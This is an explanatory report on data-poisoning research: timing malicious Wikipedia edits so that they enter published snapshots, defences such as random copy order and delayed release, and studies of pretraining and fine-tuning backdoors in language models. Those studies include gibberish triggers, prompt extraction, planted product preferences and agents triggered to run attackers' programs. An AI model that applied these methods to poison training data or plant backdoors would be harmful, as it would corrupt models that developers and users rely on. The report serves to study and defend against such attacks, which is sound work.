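For the previous snapshot, they measured how far each estimate from the fitted line was from the further end of its bracket. The true time lies inside the bracket, so the estimate cannot be off by more than that distance. In the example, the estimate of 06:48 is at most 38 minutes off. This maximum error averaged 27 minutes for English Wikipedia.

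For the next snapshot, the researchers compared the predicted times with estimates made from the snapshot once it was released. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the estimates. After adding the error in the estimates themselves, they conclude that an attacker could on average predict the true copy time to within an hour. Their measurements don't support their other claim, that an attacker can predict the time "down to the minute".

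Snapshots had been getting slightly faster, so the software usually reached an article sooner than predicted, as in the example. The caption to the paper's graph of the errors describes them as "too early", but the explanation in the text implies that the predicted times were too late. An attacker who relied on the predictions without leaving a margin would often make the edit too late for the snapshot.

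### How long malicious edits last

An error of an hour in predicting a snapshot's timing matters only if moderators usually revert malicious edits within an hour. To measure how quickly they do, Carlini and colleagues examined every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. The most direct test would have been to vandalise Wikipedia and time the response, but they considered this unethical.

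Editors usually leave a short comment with each change, and a comment on a reversion often contains a word such as "revert" or the abbreviation "rv". The researchers searched for these terms, assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. The paper gives these approximate figures:

| Time after the edit | Share of reverted edits still in place |
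|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 35% |
| 1 hour | 32% |
| 1 day | 10% |

Moderators and automated tools catch half the edits within five minutes but remove only about another 3% between half an hour and an hour. An attacker therefore gains little by predicting the copy time to within half an hour instead of an hour. To do much better, they would have to predict it to within a few minutes.

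The long delays also explain why the paper gives two very different averages. It cites a Wikipedia page for the claim that vandalism lasts a few minutes on average, which is about right for a typical edit. Its own average is 2.5 hours, because a minority of edits last far longer. Even 2.5 hours seems slightly low, since the 10% of edits that last more than a day add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and the 22% that last between an hour and a day add at least another 0.2.

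The method probably underestimates how long malicious text lasts. When a moderator reverted vandalism from several edits earlier, Carlini and colleagues measured only the time since the most recent edit. Their search terms also favored reversions by automated tools, which they expected to be faster than others. The data also omit malicious edits that nobody ever noticed, which would be the most useful to an attacker.

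Many of the edits in the data were not malicious, because editors also revert clumsy changes and take part in ordinary disputes. Moderators might remove obvious vandalism faster than these figures suggest, and subtle false statements more slowly.

### Estimating how many edits would get in

Moving the edit earlier reduces the risk of missing the copy, but gives moderators more time to remove the text first.

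Carlini and colleagues represent this choice with a shift a, which the attacker adds to every predicted copy time. If f_i is the predicted time for article i, the attacker edits at f_i + a. A negative a means editing before the predicted time, as with the 40-minute margin in the example. The estimated share of edits that get into the snapshot is:

A(a) = (1/|D|) Σ_{i∈D} [1 − p_rev(f_i + a; high_i)] × 1[f_i + a ≤ low_i]

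D is the set of articles and |D| is the number of articles in it. For each article, the formula multiplies two factors:

- **1 − p_rev(f_i + a; high_i)** is the chance that moderators have not removed the edit by high_i, the end of the article's bracket. It comes from the reversion times.
- **1[f_i + a ≤ low_i]** is 1 if the attacker edits no later than low_i, the start of the bracket, and 0 otherwise. An edit that might be too late therefore counts as a failure.

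The sum divided by |D| is the average over all the articles. The values low_i and high_i come from the new snapshot, so the researchers could calculate them only after Wikimedia published it.

Suppose the bracket for article 300 in the 20 June snapshot is 06:20 to 07:15, and the software copies the article at 06:45. The edit at 06:23 is included in the snapshot, but the formula counts it as a failure because it came after 06:20. An edit at 06:10 is early enough, and the formula gives it about a 32% chance of inclusion because it would have to last 65 minutes, until 07:15. It actually needs to last only 35 minutes, until the copy.

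Carlini and colleagues tried a range of shifts and took the best result, which was A(a) = 0.065. On this estimate, an attacker who made one timed edit to every article would get their text into 6.5% of the articles in the snapshot.

#### What 6.5% means for an attacker

An attacker would need about 15 timed edits for each one that ends up in the snapshot. That is a small effort for someone who wants a few false statements included and doesn't mind which articles contain them. Poisoning 1,000 articles would take more than 15,000 edits in under a day, or over ten a minute.

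The 6.5% is a share of articles. A long article counts as poisoned even if only one sentence in it is false, so the share of words poisoned would be much lower unless the attacker replaced whole articles, which moderators would notice sooner.

Carlini and colleagues point out that 6.5% is orders of magnitude more than earlier poisoning attacks needed. The comparison is loose, because in the work they cite, Carlini and Terzis poisoned image models and measured the rate in picture-caption pairs. It still suggests that an attacker would not have to edit most of Wikipedia.

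Timing an edit appears to make it much more likely to end up in a snapshot. Snapshots are about 15 days apart and edits last 2.5 hours on average, so an edit made at a random moment has about a 0.7% chance of being in place when the software copies the article. The estimated chance for timed edits is roughly nine times higher. Both figures are probably too low, so the ratio is only approximate.

#### Why the estimate is cautious

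The brackets make the estimate cautious in both directions, as in the example, because the attacker's edit has to come before the bracket starts and last until it ends. This affects articles in chunks with few edits most, since their brackets are wide.

The formula also allows only one attempt per article. An attacker interested in a single article could restore the false text after each reversion until the article is copied, and could try again at the next snapshot. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance, 24 attempts over a year would give about an 80% chance of getting into at least one snapshot. Real attempts would not be independent, since some articles have much more watchful editors than others. A success would affect only clients who used that snapshot.

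Even allowing for the brackets, 6.5% looks low given the paper's other figures. If an attacker edited every article 12 hours before its predicted copy time, almost none of the edits would be too late, because the predictions are off by only around half an hour. Each edit would have to last a little over 12 hours, and about 10% of reverted edits last a full day. This crude plan should therefore succeed at least 10% of the time, yet 6.5% is supposed to be the best result.

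Carlini and colleagues don't report which shift gave 6.5% or how wide a range they tried. They may have tried only short shifts, or very wide brackets may have been more common than the averages suggest.

#### Why the estimate is also generous

The researchers chose the best shift after seeing the snapshot, which a real attacker could not do. They admit that this is a form of cheating but do not consider it serious, since an attacker could choose a good shift in advance by studying many earlier snapshots.

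The start time causes a similar problem for some articles. Wikimedia's statistics show t_0 only once the snapshot is running, but the software copies the first articles in each chunk soon after that. To edit one of these articles an hour before its copy time, the attacker would have to guess when the snapshot would start.

Wikipedia's own protections are probably a greater obstacle to a large attack. The site limits how quickly people can edit and blocks addresses that vandalise it, and the estimate accounts for neither. It also assumes that moderators would react at their usual speed, although thousands of malicious edits on one day would probably put them on alert. Carlini and colleagues accept that these protections would probably keep an attacker from reaching 6.5%. An attacker who needs to edit only one or two articles is much less likely to trigger them.

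### Wikipedia in other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 of the 39 non-English languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset of Wikipedia text that developers often use to train multilingual models. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they had no access to those snapshots for the dates they studied, and Tagalog because there was too little data.

The estimated share of articles an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across the 35 languages, with a median of 8.2%. The share was higher than for English in 22 of them.

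The researchers attribute most of the difference to timing. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so the predicted times tend to be more accurate. It also changes less between snapshots, so the workers' speed is more stable. This may be why some larger Wikipedias, including the Spanish and Italian ones, had results close to English.

The low figures need more caution than the high ones. A language with few edits has few included and missing edits to narrow the brackets, so the brackets are wide and the formula counts many successful edits as failures. Carlini and colleagues attribute the very low results for some small Wikipedias, such as Slovak and Slovenian, to this. A low figure may therefore mean only that the researchers could not work out the copy times, and the smallest Wikipedias could be among the easiest to poison.

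The reversion times are also less certain in other languages. The researchers started with terms that editors use in every language, such as "rv", and looked for local words with a similar meaning. They checked sample comments to confirm that each new word marked reversions. None of the researchers was an active contributor to any Wikipedia, and they don't claim that their word lists are complete.

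In the first version of the paper, the caption for these results stated that multilingual Wikipedia "may be more vulnerable" than English Wikipedia. The 2024 revision changed this to "is more vulnerable", although the figures stayed the same. The earlier wording fits the evidence better, since the estimates for 13 of the 35 languages were no higher than the estimate for English. The possible harm is greater outside English, though, because multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

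### An attack that nobody has tested

Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's public data to calculate what would probably have happened in a frontrunning attack. They made no edits to Wikipedia, so they never observed such an attack succeed. They tested split-view poisoning more fully by buying lapsed domains, receiving real download requests and training a model on altered images in a private copy of LAION-400M.

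The calculation is weakest in estimating how moderators would respond, because it applies the record of ordinary reversions to hypothetical malicious edits. The prediction of when articles would be copied is better supported, because the researchers could check it against a later snapshot. There is little doubt that a snapshot can preserve text that moderators later remove, because it contains whatever revision was newest when the article was copied.

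Researchers could test more of the attack without vandalising Wikipedia themselves. Vandals edit it all the time, and some of their edits must fall shortly before an article is copied. Researchers could count how many of these edits appear in the published snapshot and compare the result with the formula's predictions. This would not show how moderators would respond to a coordinated campaign.

Before publishing the paper, Carlini and colleagues described the attack to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the vulnerability.

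## Random order and delayed release as defences for Wikipedia's snapshots

After describing the attack to Wikimedia, Carlini and colleagues also sent it two suggested defences. Both make false text stay on the page longer before it can end up in a published snapshot. If an attacker edits article i at time t̂_i and the software copies it at t_i, the text has to last for

d = t_i − t̂_i

An attacker who can predict t_i can keep d to an hour or less. Both defences aim to raise d above Δ, the time moderators need to find and undo a malicious edit. The curator can copy the articles in an unpredictable order, so that the attacker has to edit well in advance. The curator can also hold back the finished copy to give moderators time to undo such edits.

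### Copying articles in random order

If Wikimedia shuffled the articles and kept the order secret, an attacker would know only that the software would reach an article at some point during the snapshot, which took nearly a day for English Wikipedia in 2022.

Suppose the snapshot takes T hours, the software is equally likely to copy the article at any moment in that period, and moderators revert the false edit after R hours. An edit made at the start gets into the snapshot if the software reaches the article within R hours, so its chance is R/T, or 1 if R is longer than T. Averaging over the different values of R gives:

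chance of being copied = E[min(R, T)] / T

Attackers don't benefit from starting later. The probability that the snapshot captures an edit made s hours into it is E[min(R, T − s)]/T, which shrinks as s grows because the software is more likely to have already copied the article.

Carlini and colleagues claim that random order would protect 89.5% of articles, based on their average reversion time of 2.5 hours and a 24-hour snapshot. The unprotected share is 2.5/24, or about 10%.

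The true figure is probably somewhat worse, because the 2.5-hour average looks low given the reversion times it is based on. Those times put the chance between 11% and 33%, and a smooth curve through them gives about 17%.

Even 10% is higher than the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for the attack with no defence, but the 6.5% is a lower bound, calculated by treating every doubtful case as a failure, and the 10% includes no such deductions. A fairer comparison is with the 32% of reverted edits that last at least an hour, since an attacker who knows the order can usually time an edit to within an hour. On that comparison, random order would cut the attacker's chance by between a half and two thirds.

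### Holding the snapshot back

Under delayed release, the curator would copy each article as usual and then wait for a period W before publishing. During the wait, the curator would apply to the snapshot any corrections that trusted editors made to the live articles.

In the earlier example, the software copies the false text at 14:00 and a moderator restores the article at 14:20. If the curator waits a day before publishing the snapshot, they see the correction and apply it to the stored copy first.

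Carlini and colleagues calculate that extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%, cutting the number that get through by four-fifths. Starting from five minutes overstates the benefit, because their attacker could only time an edit to within about an hour. Starting from an hour, the share that gets through falls by about two-thirds, from 32% to 10%.

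The table compares the options using reversion times for English Wikipedia. It leaves out malicious edits that nobody reverts, which none of the options would stop.

| Snapshot method | When the attacker edits | Share of edits that get in |
|---|---|---|
| Known order | 5 minutes before the copy | 50% |
| Known order | 1 hour before the copy | 32% |
| Random order over 24 hours | At the start | 10% (Carlini and colleagues), or 11% to 33% from the reversion times |
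| Known order, one-day wait | Shortly before the copy | About 10% |

#### Whose corrections count

The curator cannot apply everyone's later edits, because the attacker would then make the false edit just before the waiting period ended. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers could also use the period to selectively delete or revert good text. They would therefore accept later changes only from trusted moderators, but they leave open who would qualify.

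This rule can let false text into the published snapshot. Suppose the attacker makes the false edit at 13:50 and undoes it at 14:05, just after the copy. Trusted editors then have nothing to fix in the live article. The curator ignores the 14:05 correction because it came from an untrusted account, and so publishes the false text. The same happens if an ordinary reader fixes the page before a trusted editor does.

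The curator could avoid this problem by publishing the newest revision of each article that stayed in place for at least a day. The false revision lasted only 15 minutes, so it would not qualify, whoever removed it. Attackers could still keep good edits out of the snapshot by repeatedly editing the page. On a busy article, every recent revision may be replaced within a day, so the snapshot would contain older text.

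Clients could apply the age rule without Wikimedia's help, because the files containing every revision also record when each was made. The main difficulty is handling so much data. In *SQL metadata files problem*, The Anome, who needed the data for a Wikipedia bot, complained of having no way to process the full files, "with their terabytes of text".

### Attackers who could still get through

Attackers who use several accounts are a bigger problem for random order than for delayed release. Carlini and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot use a series of accounts to restore the false text after each reversion. If an attacker can restore it quickly, the text stays on the page for most of the day, and the software will probably copy it whatever the order. With delayed release, restoring the text after the copy has no effect, because the curator ignores the attacker's later edits. A trusted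 editor who removes the text at any point during the wait also removes it from the snapshot.

Both defences are weak on articles that moderators rarely check. If a false statement typically lasts a week on such an article, neither shuffling a one-day snapshot nor delaying its release by a day will keep the statement out. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect attackers to favour less active articles and languages with fewer moderators.

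Random order works less well for small Wikipedias because the software copies them too quickly. If a snapshot takes one hour, an edit made at the start has a 35% to 47% chance of being included, even if moderators revert edits as fast as on English Wikipedia. For random order to help, Wikimedia would have to spread the copying over a much longer period. Delaying release works for a wiki of any size, though the delay may need to be longer where there are few moderators.

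Neither defence helps if reviewers see nothing wrong with a malicious edit, since more time for review then makes little difference. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who makes small changes over time that look valid to human reviewers and affect only what a model learns.

### What Wikimedia has changed since

Wikimedia does not appear to have adopted or rejected either defence in any public ticket or statement. It has changed its snapshots in other ways, which its engineers discuss on Phabricator, its public system for tracking technical work.

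#### One snapshot a month

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision from 12 January 2026 to stop the mid-month snapshots. The run due on 20 January never started, and users found out before Wikimedia had announced the change. One complained that the change had broken their workflow. Wikimedia confirmed in a reply to The Anome that it now produces the database files only on the 1st of the month, instead of on the 1st and 20th.

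Monthly snapshots give an attacker 12 chances a year instead of 24. If each timed edit had an independent 6.5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year would fall from about 80% to 55%. But the date is as easy to predict as before, and a malicious edit that gets in now stays in the latest snapshot for a month.

The complaint also shows why Wikimedia might not want an irregular schedule, because many people have built software around its dates. Random order would avoid that problem, as it changes only the copying process. Releases delayed by a day could still follow a fixed timetable.

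#### The older snapshot software

The January decision also marked the older XML files, which contain wiki text, as deprecated. But an engineer explains in the same ticket that the deprecation applies only to the files with every page's current text and those with the full revision history. Wikimedia has no plan to stop using the older software to make pages-articles, the file of current article text. The new system has no direct equivalent, so anyone who wants only articles has a reason to keep using the old file.

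Wikimedia moved the older software to new infrastructure in 2025, but there is no sign that it shuffled the articles. A ticket from September 2025, OloffTheMeta's *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (2025), includes a log of the English files. Their names still give consecutive ranges of page IDs, and the first file covers IDs 1 to 41,242, as it did in October 2020. Outsiders could also still follow a run's progress on the status page.

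File names don't prove that workers still move through each range at a steady speed, so someone would have to repeat the timing analysis to know how well the old predictions work. Technical faults may also make some runs irregular. In September 2025, a job that joins finished files ran four times, probably after running out of memory, and produced a file three times the normal size. A similar fault during copying could spoil an attacker's prediction, but faults aren't a reliable defence.

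#### The newer exports

Wikimedia calls the replacement files MediaWiki Content File Exports, and engineers often call the system Dumps 2. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* says the purpose is to guarantee a level of service and turn off the old XML export. It does not list poisoning as a reason.

The new system no longer visits the live articles one by one. It works in three stages:

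1. Wikimedia's servers publish a stream of page changes.
2. Software uses the stream to update large tables of page content. The table of current revisions gets an update every day, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*.
3. A monthly job, scheduled for the 1st, turns the tables into files for people to download.

An attacker can no longer work out an article's copy time from its ID, because the deadline depends on when the table was last updated. But the change could make the attack easier. If the daily update always includes edits up to midnight, for example, midnight is the deadline for every article. The attacker could find this deadline by checking which edits the previous export included, and would have far more evidence than before because all the articles would share it.

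The actual deadline may be less regular. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* reports a full run of the history export that processed the 26 largest wikis one at a time. This took almost six days, including about 26 hours for English Wikipedia and more than three days for Wikidata, a database of facts. The deadline depends on a wiki's place in the queue if the job reads the newest version of the table when that wiki's turn comes, but not if it reads the table as it stood on the 1st.

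A delay between an edit and its publication protects the snapshot only if the curator uses it to apply corrections. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* set a design target of publishing the files at most two days after the data, but this was a maximum delay, meant to limit how stale the files could be. The new system should make corrections easier to apply, since its tables already receive each day's reversions. Wikimedia would mainly have to decide whose corrections to accept.

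Some clients can also avoid the public timetable. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers snapshots that refresh on a schedule the client controls, and clients with a free account can request one each month. An attacker who doesn't know when a client will request a snapshot has to guess when to make the edit. If false text lasts 2.5 hours and the client picks a random moment in a 30-day month, a single edit has about a 0.35% chance of appearing in the snapshot. That estimate assumes the service makes a fresh copy on request. If it prepares the files at fixed hours, an attacker could aim for those hours.

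### Training models on separate time periods

Developers can also use time as a defence during training. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit how long an attack can last rather than how many malicious examples it can add, because an attacker may be able to post thousands of examples in a day but cannot post them retroactively.

Each training example in their threat model has an input x, a label y and a timestamp t showing when it became available. Attackers can choose when to act but cannot set the timestamps directly. Wang and Feizi then measure an attack in two ways:

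- **Earliness:** how long before the end of data collection the attack began, t_end − t_first + 1.
- **Duration:** how long the attack lasted, t_last − t_first + 1.

t_first and t_last are the earliest and latest timestamps among all the examples the attacker added or removed. The extra 1 counts both the first and last periods, so an attack confined to one month has a duration of one month.

Temporal aggregation is a defence in which developers train a separate model for each period, using only data from the latest n periods available at the time. The newest k models vote on every prediction. Developers can reuse the older models, so they need to train only one new model per period.

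With n = 1 and k = 24, for example, each of 24 models is trained on one month of data. If 16 of them would classify a news headline as "travel" and 8 as "wellness" without an attack, an attack that began in the last three months can have affected only the newest three models. In the worst case, it switches all three from "travel" to "wellness", but "travel" still wins 13 to 11, however many malicious examples those three months contain. An attack that began a month earlier could force a tie at 12 votes each.

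An attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models, because each month's data goes into n of them. Training each model on more months of data therefore lets a short attack affect more models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, in 41 categories. They used the first 36 months only for training and tested the models on headlines from the other 35. A single model trained on the latest month classified 54.09% of headlines correctly, and voting reduced accuracy only slightly. With 24 one-month models, a sizable share of the predictions were provably safe against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before the end of data collection, or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Wang and Feizi calculated these results from vote counts and the proof, using data they assumed was clean.

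#### Whether this suits Wikipedia

Frontrunning fits the threat model well in some respects, because the attacker is active only briefly and Wikipedia records the time of every edit. But the timestamp of an article's newest revision is a poor guide to the age of its text, because changing one word gives the whole article a new date even if the rest is years old.

A developer could instead train one model on each monthly snapshot and have the models vote. A false statement that moderators removed soon after a snapshot was taken would appear only in that snapshot and could affect only one of the 24 models. A false statement that nobody noticed would appear in every later snapshot and could eventually win the vote.

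This defence would take much more computation for Wikipedia than it did in the headline experiment. Wang and Feizi used one pre-trained language model, RoBERTa, to turn all the headlines into lists of numbers, and trained only a small classifier for each month. With Wikipedia, the attacker's text could enter when a developer trains the large model itself. If all 24 small classifiers relied on one poisoned language model, it could cause errors in all of them at once, and the proof does not cover that case. Avoiding this would require training and running 24 large models. Developers would also need a way to take a vote among the models on long passages of text, which is harder than voting on one of 41 categories.

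The method is even less suited to defending against split-view poisoning. If a developer dates each picture by when the maintainer listed it, someone who buys a lapsed domain can give a new picture an old date, which breaks the method's central assumption. Using the download date would preserve the assumption, but nearly all the pictures in a single download would fall into the same period, leaving few separate models to vote.

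## How much poisoned text changes a language model

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get text into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot, but they didn't train a language model on a snapshot poisoned this way. Other teams have since poisoned training text to see how much poisoned text it takes to change a model.

A language model's training has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of example conversations and ratings to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Wikipedia snapshots go into pretraining, so a malicious edit affects an assistant's users only if its effect survives post-training.

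### Four attacks with 0.1% of the tokens

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Each model read 100 billion tokens, mostly from Dolma, an openly published training corpus. The researchers made 0.1% of the tokens malicious, or 100 million. They tried four goals, using separate models for each:

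| Goal | What the poisoned model should do | Trigger needed | Survived post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Context extraction | Repeat the text in its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaking | Obey harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer a chosen product or state a chosen falsehood | No | Yes |

The malicious documents looked like chat transcripts and appeared at random points in the training text. An outside attacker wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations, so the researchers copied the formats of five existing chatbots and avoided the one their own models would use.

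The gibberish attack was the most effective. Even after post-training, poisoned models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers were as coherent as those of clean models, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

In context-extraction tests on models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more text than a hand-written request designed to make a clean model reveal its prompt.

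Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the chosen subject. One poisoned model produced the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California. Zhang and colleagues mainly measured the effect indirectly, by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the opposite sentence. This doesn't show how often the model would generate the claim on its own.

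The jailbreaking attack failed. After post-training, poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern, so the attack may work on more capable ones.

The researchers then repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. At 0.01% of tokens it worked about as well as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. They didn't test the other three attacks below 0.1%.

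### 250 documents

Every model in that study was trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% of it was always 100 million tokens. The results therefore couldn't show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training text or a certain number of tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model read 260 billion tokens and the smallest 12 billion. The team also trained models of the two smaller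 sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

For each of these eight combinations, the researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 malicious documents. They trained each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each malicious document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 the attack failed.

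The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger model.

The earlier gibberish results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found clear success at a poisoning rate of 0.001% but not at 0.0001%, the next rate they tried. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, those rates equal a million and 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies within that range, between about 170,000 and 420,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote their documents differently and only Zhang and colleagues measured the gibberish attack after post-training.

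The "near-constant" finding is also imprecise. The study compared only three document counts, which place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have risen by up to two and a half times undetected. Even that increase would be small. If the threshold had grown that much between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens and kept growing at the same rate, a corpus 50 times larger still would need fewer than 700 documents.

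#### Language switching and harmful requests

Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours in experiments that needed less computation. In one, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through. They added documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whether these made up 0.1% of the examples or as much as 5%.

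The other behaviour was obeying harmful requests when a trigger was present. The researchers poisoned fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern when they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to pass an 80% success rate, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

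The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. In a test with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, raised the number from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 was measured for one behaviour under one set of conditions, so another developer's threshold could be several times higher or lower.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the related objection that the 250 documents only made models produce gibberish, and that the largest model was far smaller than frontier models. The result makes poisoning a large model more plausible, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data.

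### When the share still matters

Some effects do depend on the share of poisoned text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a way to give a model a hidden preference during fine-tuning. They instructed one model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, and to answer unrelated questions briefly. They then removed any answer that seemed to refer to the subject and trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite religion, the second model often named Catholicism.

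Doubling a dataset from 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples to 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean had no visible effect on how well the poisoning worked. Both versions were 40% poisoned.

The difference may arise because a backdoor has a trigger and this preference doesn't. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it rarely teaches the model to respond differently to the trigger. But any clean example that favors a different answer can weaken a general preference. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, and the two teams also used very different kinds of poison.

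The number of poisoned examples alone doesn't always determine whether fine-tuning plants a backdoor, either. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted behaviour was to answer Michael, but not control prompts, in German. Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Without clean examples, even 100,000 poisoned ones produced the behaviour at most 4% of the time.

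Clean data could also weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded less often once the average training batch (the group of examples a model processes at each step) contained fewer than one of them. With 1,500, it still worked with up to 400,000 clean examples. The attack seems to need a minimum number of poisoned examples here too, but near that minimum the amount of clean data matters.

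General damage to a model depends on the share as well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on ordinary text. If ε is the share of pretraining tokens that are poisoned, the relative increase in perplexity is approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are fitted constants that change with the model's size and the length of training. If an attacker can add only k poisoned tokens to a corpus of N, ε is k/N, so the damage shrinks as the corpus grows. Halder and colleagues deliberately used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies, and they didn't test backdoors. Their result suggests that a few hundred documents would do little general harm to a model trained on trillions of tokens, even if they could still plant a backdoor.

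### Whether the effect outlasts post-training

Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. They did try a simple form of post-training on the language-switching backdoor. Training the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the attack's success to almost zero.

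That training was unusually well suited to removing the backdoor, because it taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour. The researchers chose it because switching to German stood in for a harmful behaviour, and developers do train models to refuse harmful requests. It is a fair comparison for jailbreaking, which also failed to survive in Zhang and colleagues' study, but is less relevant to a backdoor that developers have no reason to train against.

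#### Biased comparisons

The evidence on biased comparisons is mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's chosen company.

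After pretraining with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured that choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After post-training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues had found that the bias persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so whether it persists may depend on the post-training data or the length of pretraining.

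Graf and colleagues' results before post-training also allow a rough check on whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share of the training data matters for this goal. Their training data contained about 40 tokens per model parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on about 270,000 poisoned tokens. The bias rose by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger one, which was trained on eleven times as much text overall. The results were less similar in another pair, each trained on 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens. The bias shifted by 16.0 points in the 150-million-parameter model and 11.2 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

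#### Commands on a user's computer

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their models were agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer, and the trigger was meant to make them download and run a program from the attacker's website. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through three stages of clean post-training.

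With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the backdoor survived, and larger models were more vulnerable. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a company's computers. It produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.1% in the smallest model. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so these figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed.

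The form of the poison made a large difference. Chat transcripts showing the malicious behaviour achieved only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. The 92.7% came from ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a routine software change. On Wikipedia, a chat transcript would look out of place, but a false statement in plain prose might not.

Hu and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only with the rare string as the trigger, in one 4-billion-parameter model per rate. The backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% (about 14 of around 1,000 prompts) at 0.0005%. The lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, which together contain about as many tokens as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. The abstract of Hu and colleagues' paper reports the 92% result and the backdoor's survival at 0.0005% in one sentence,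 but the two results come from different triggers.

All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether this backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training data. It does show that the number needed to make a model produce gibberish may be far too small to make another kind of backdoor work reliably.

### Why count and share lead to different judgements

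If an attack needs to poison a share p of a corpus of N documents, the attacker must plant k = pN documents, so the work grows with the corpus. If the attack instead needs a fixed number k₀ of poisoned documents, the required share is k₀/N, which shrinks as the corpus grows.

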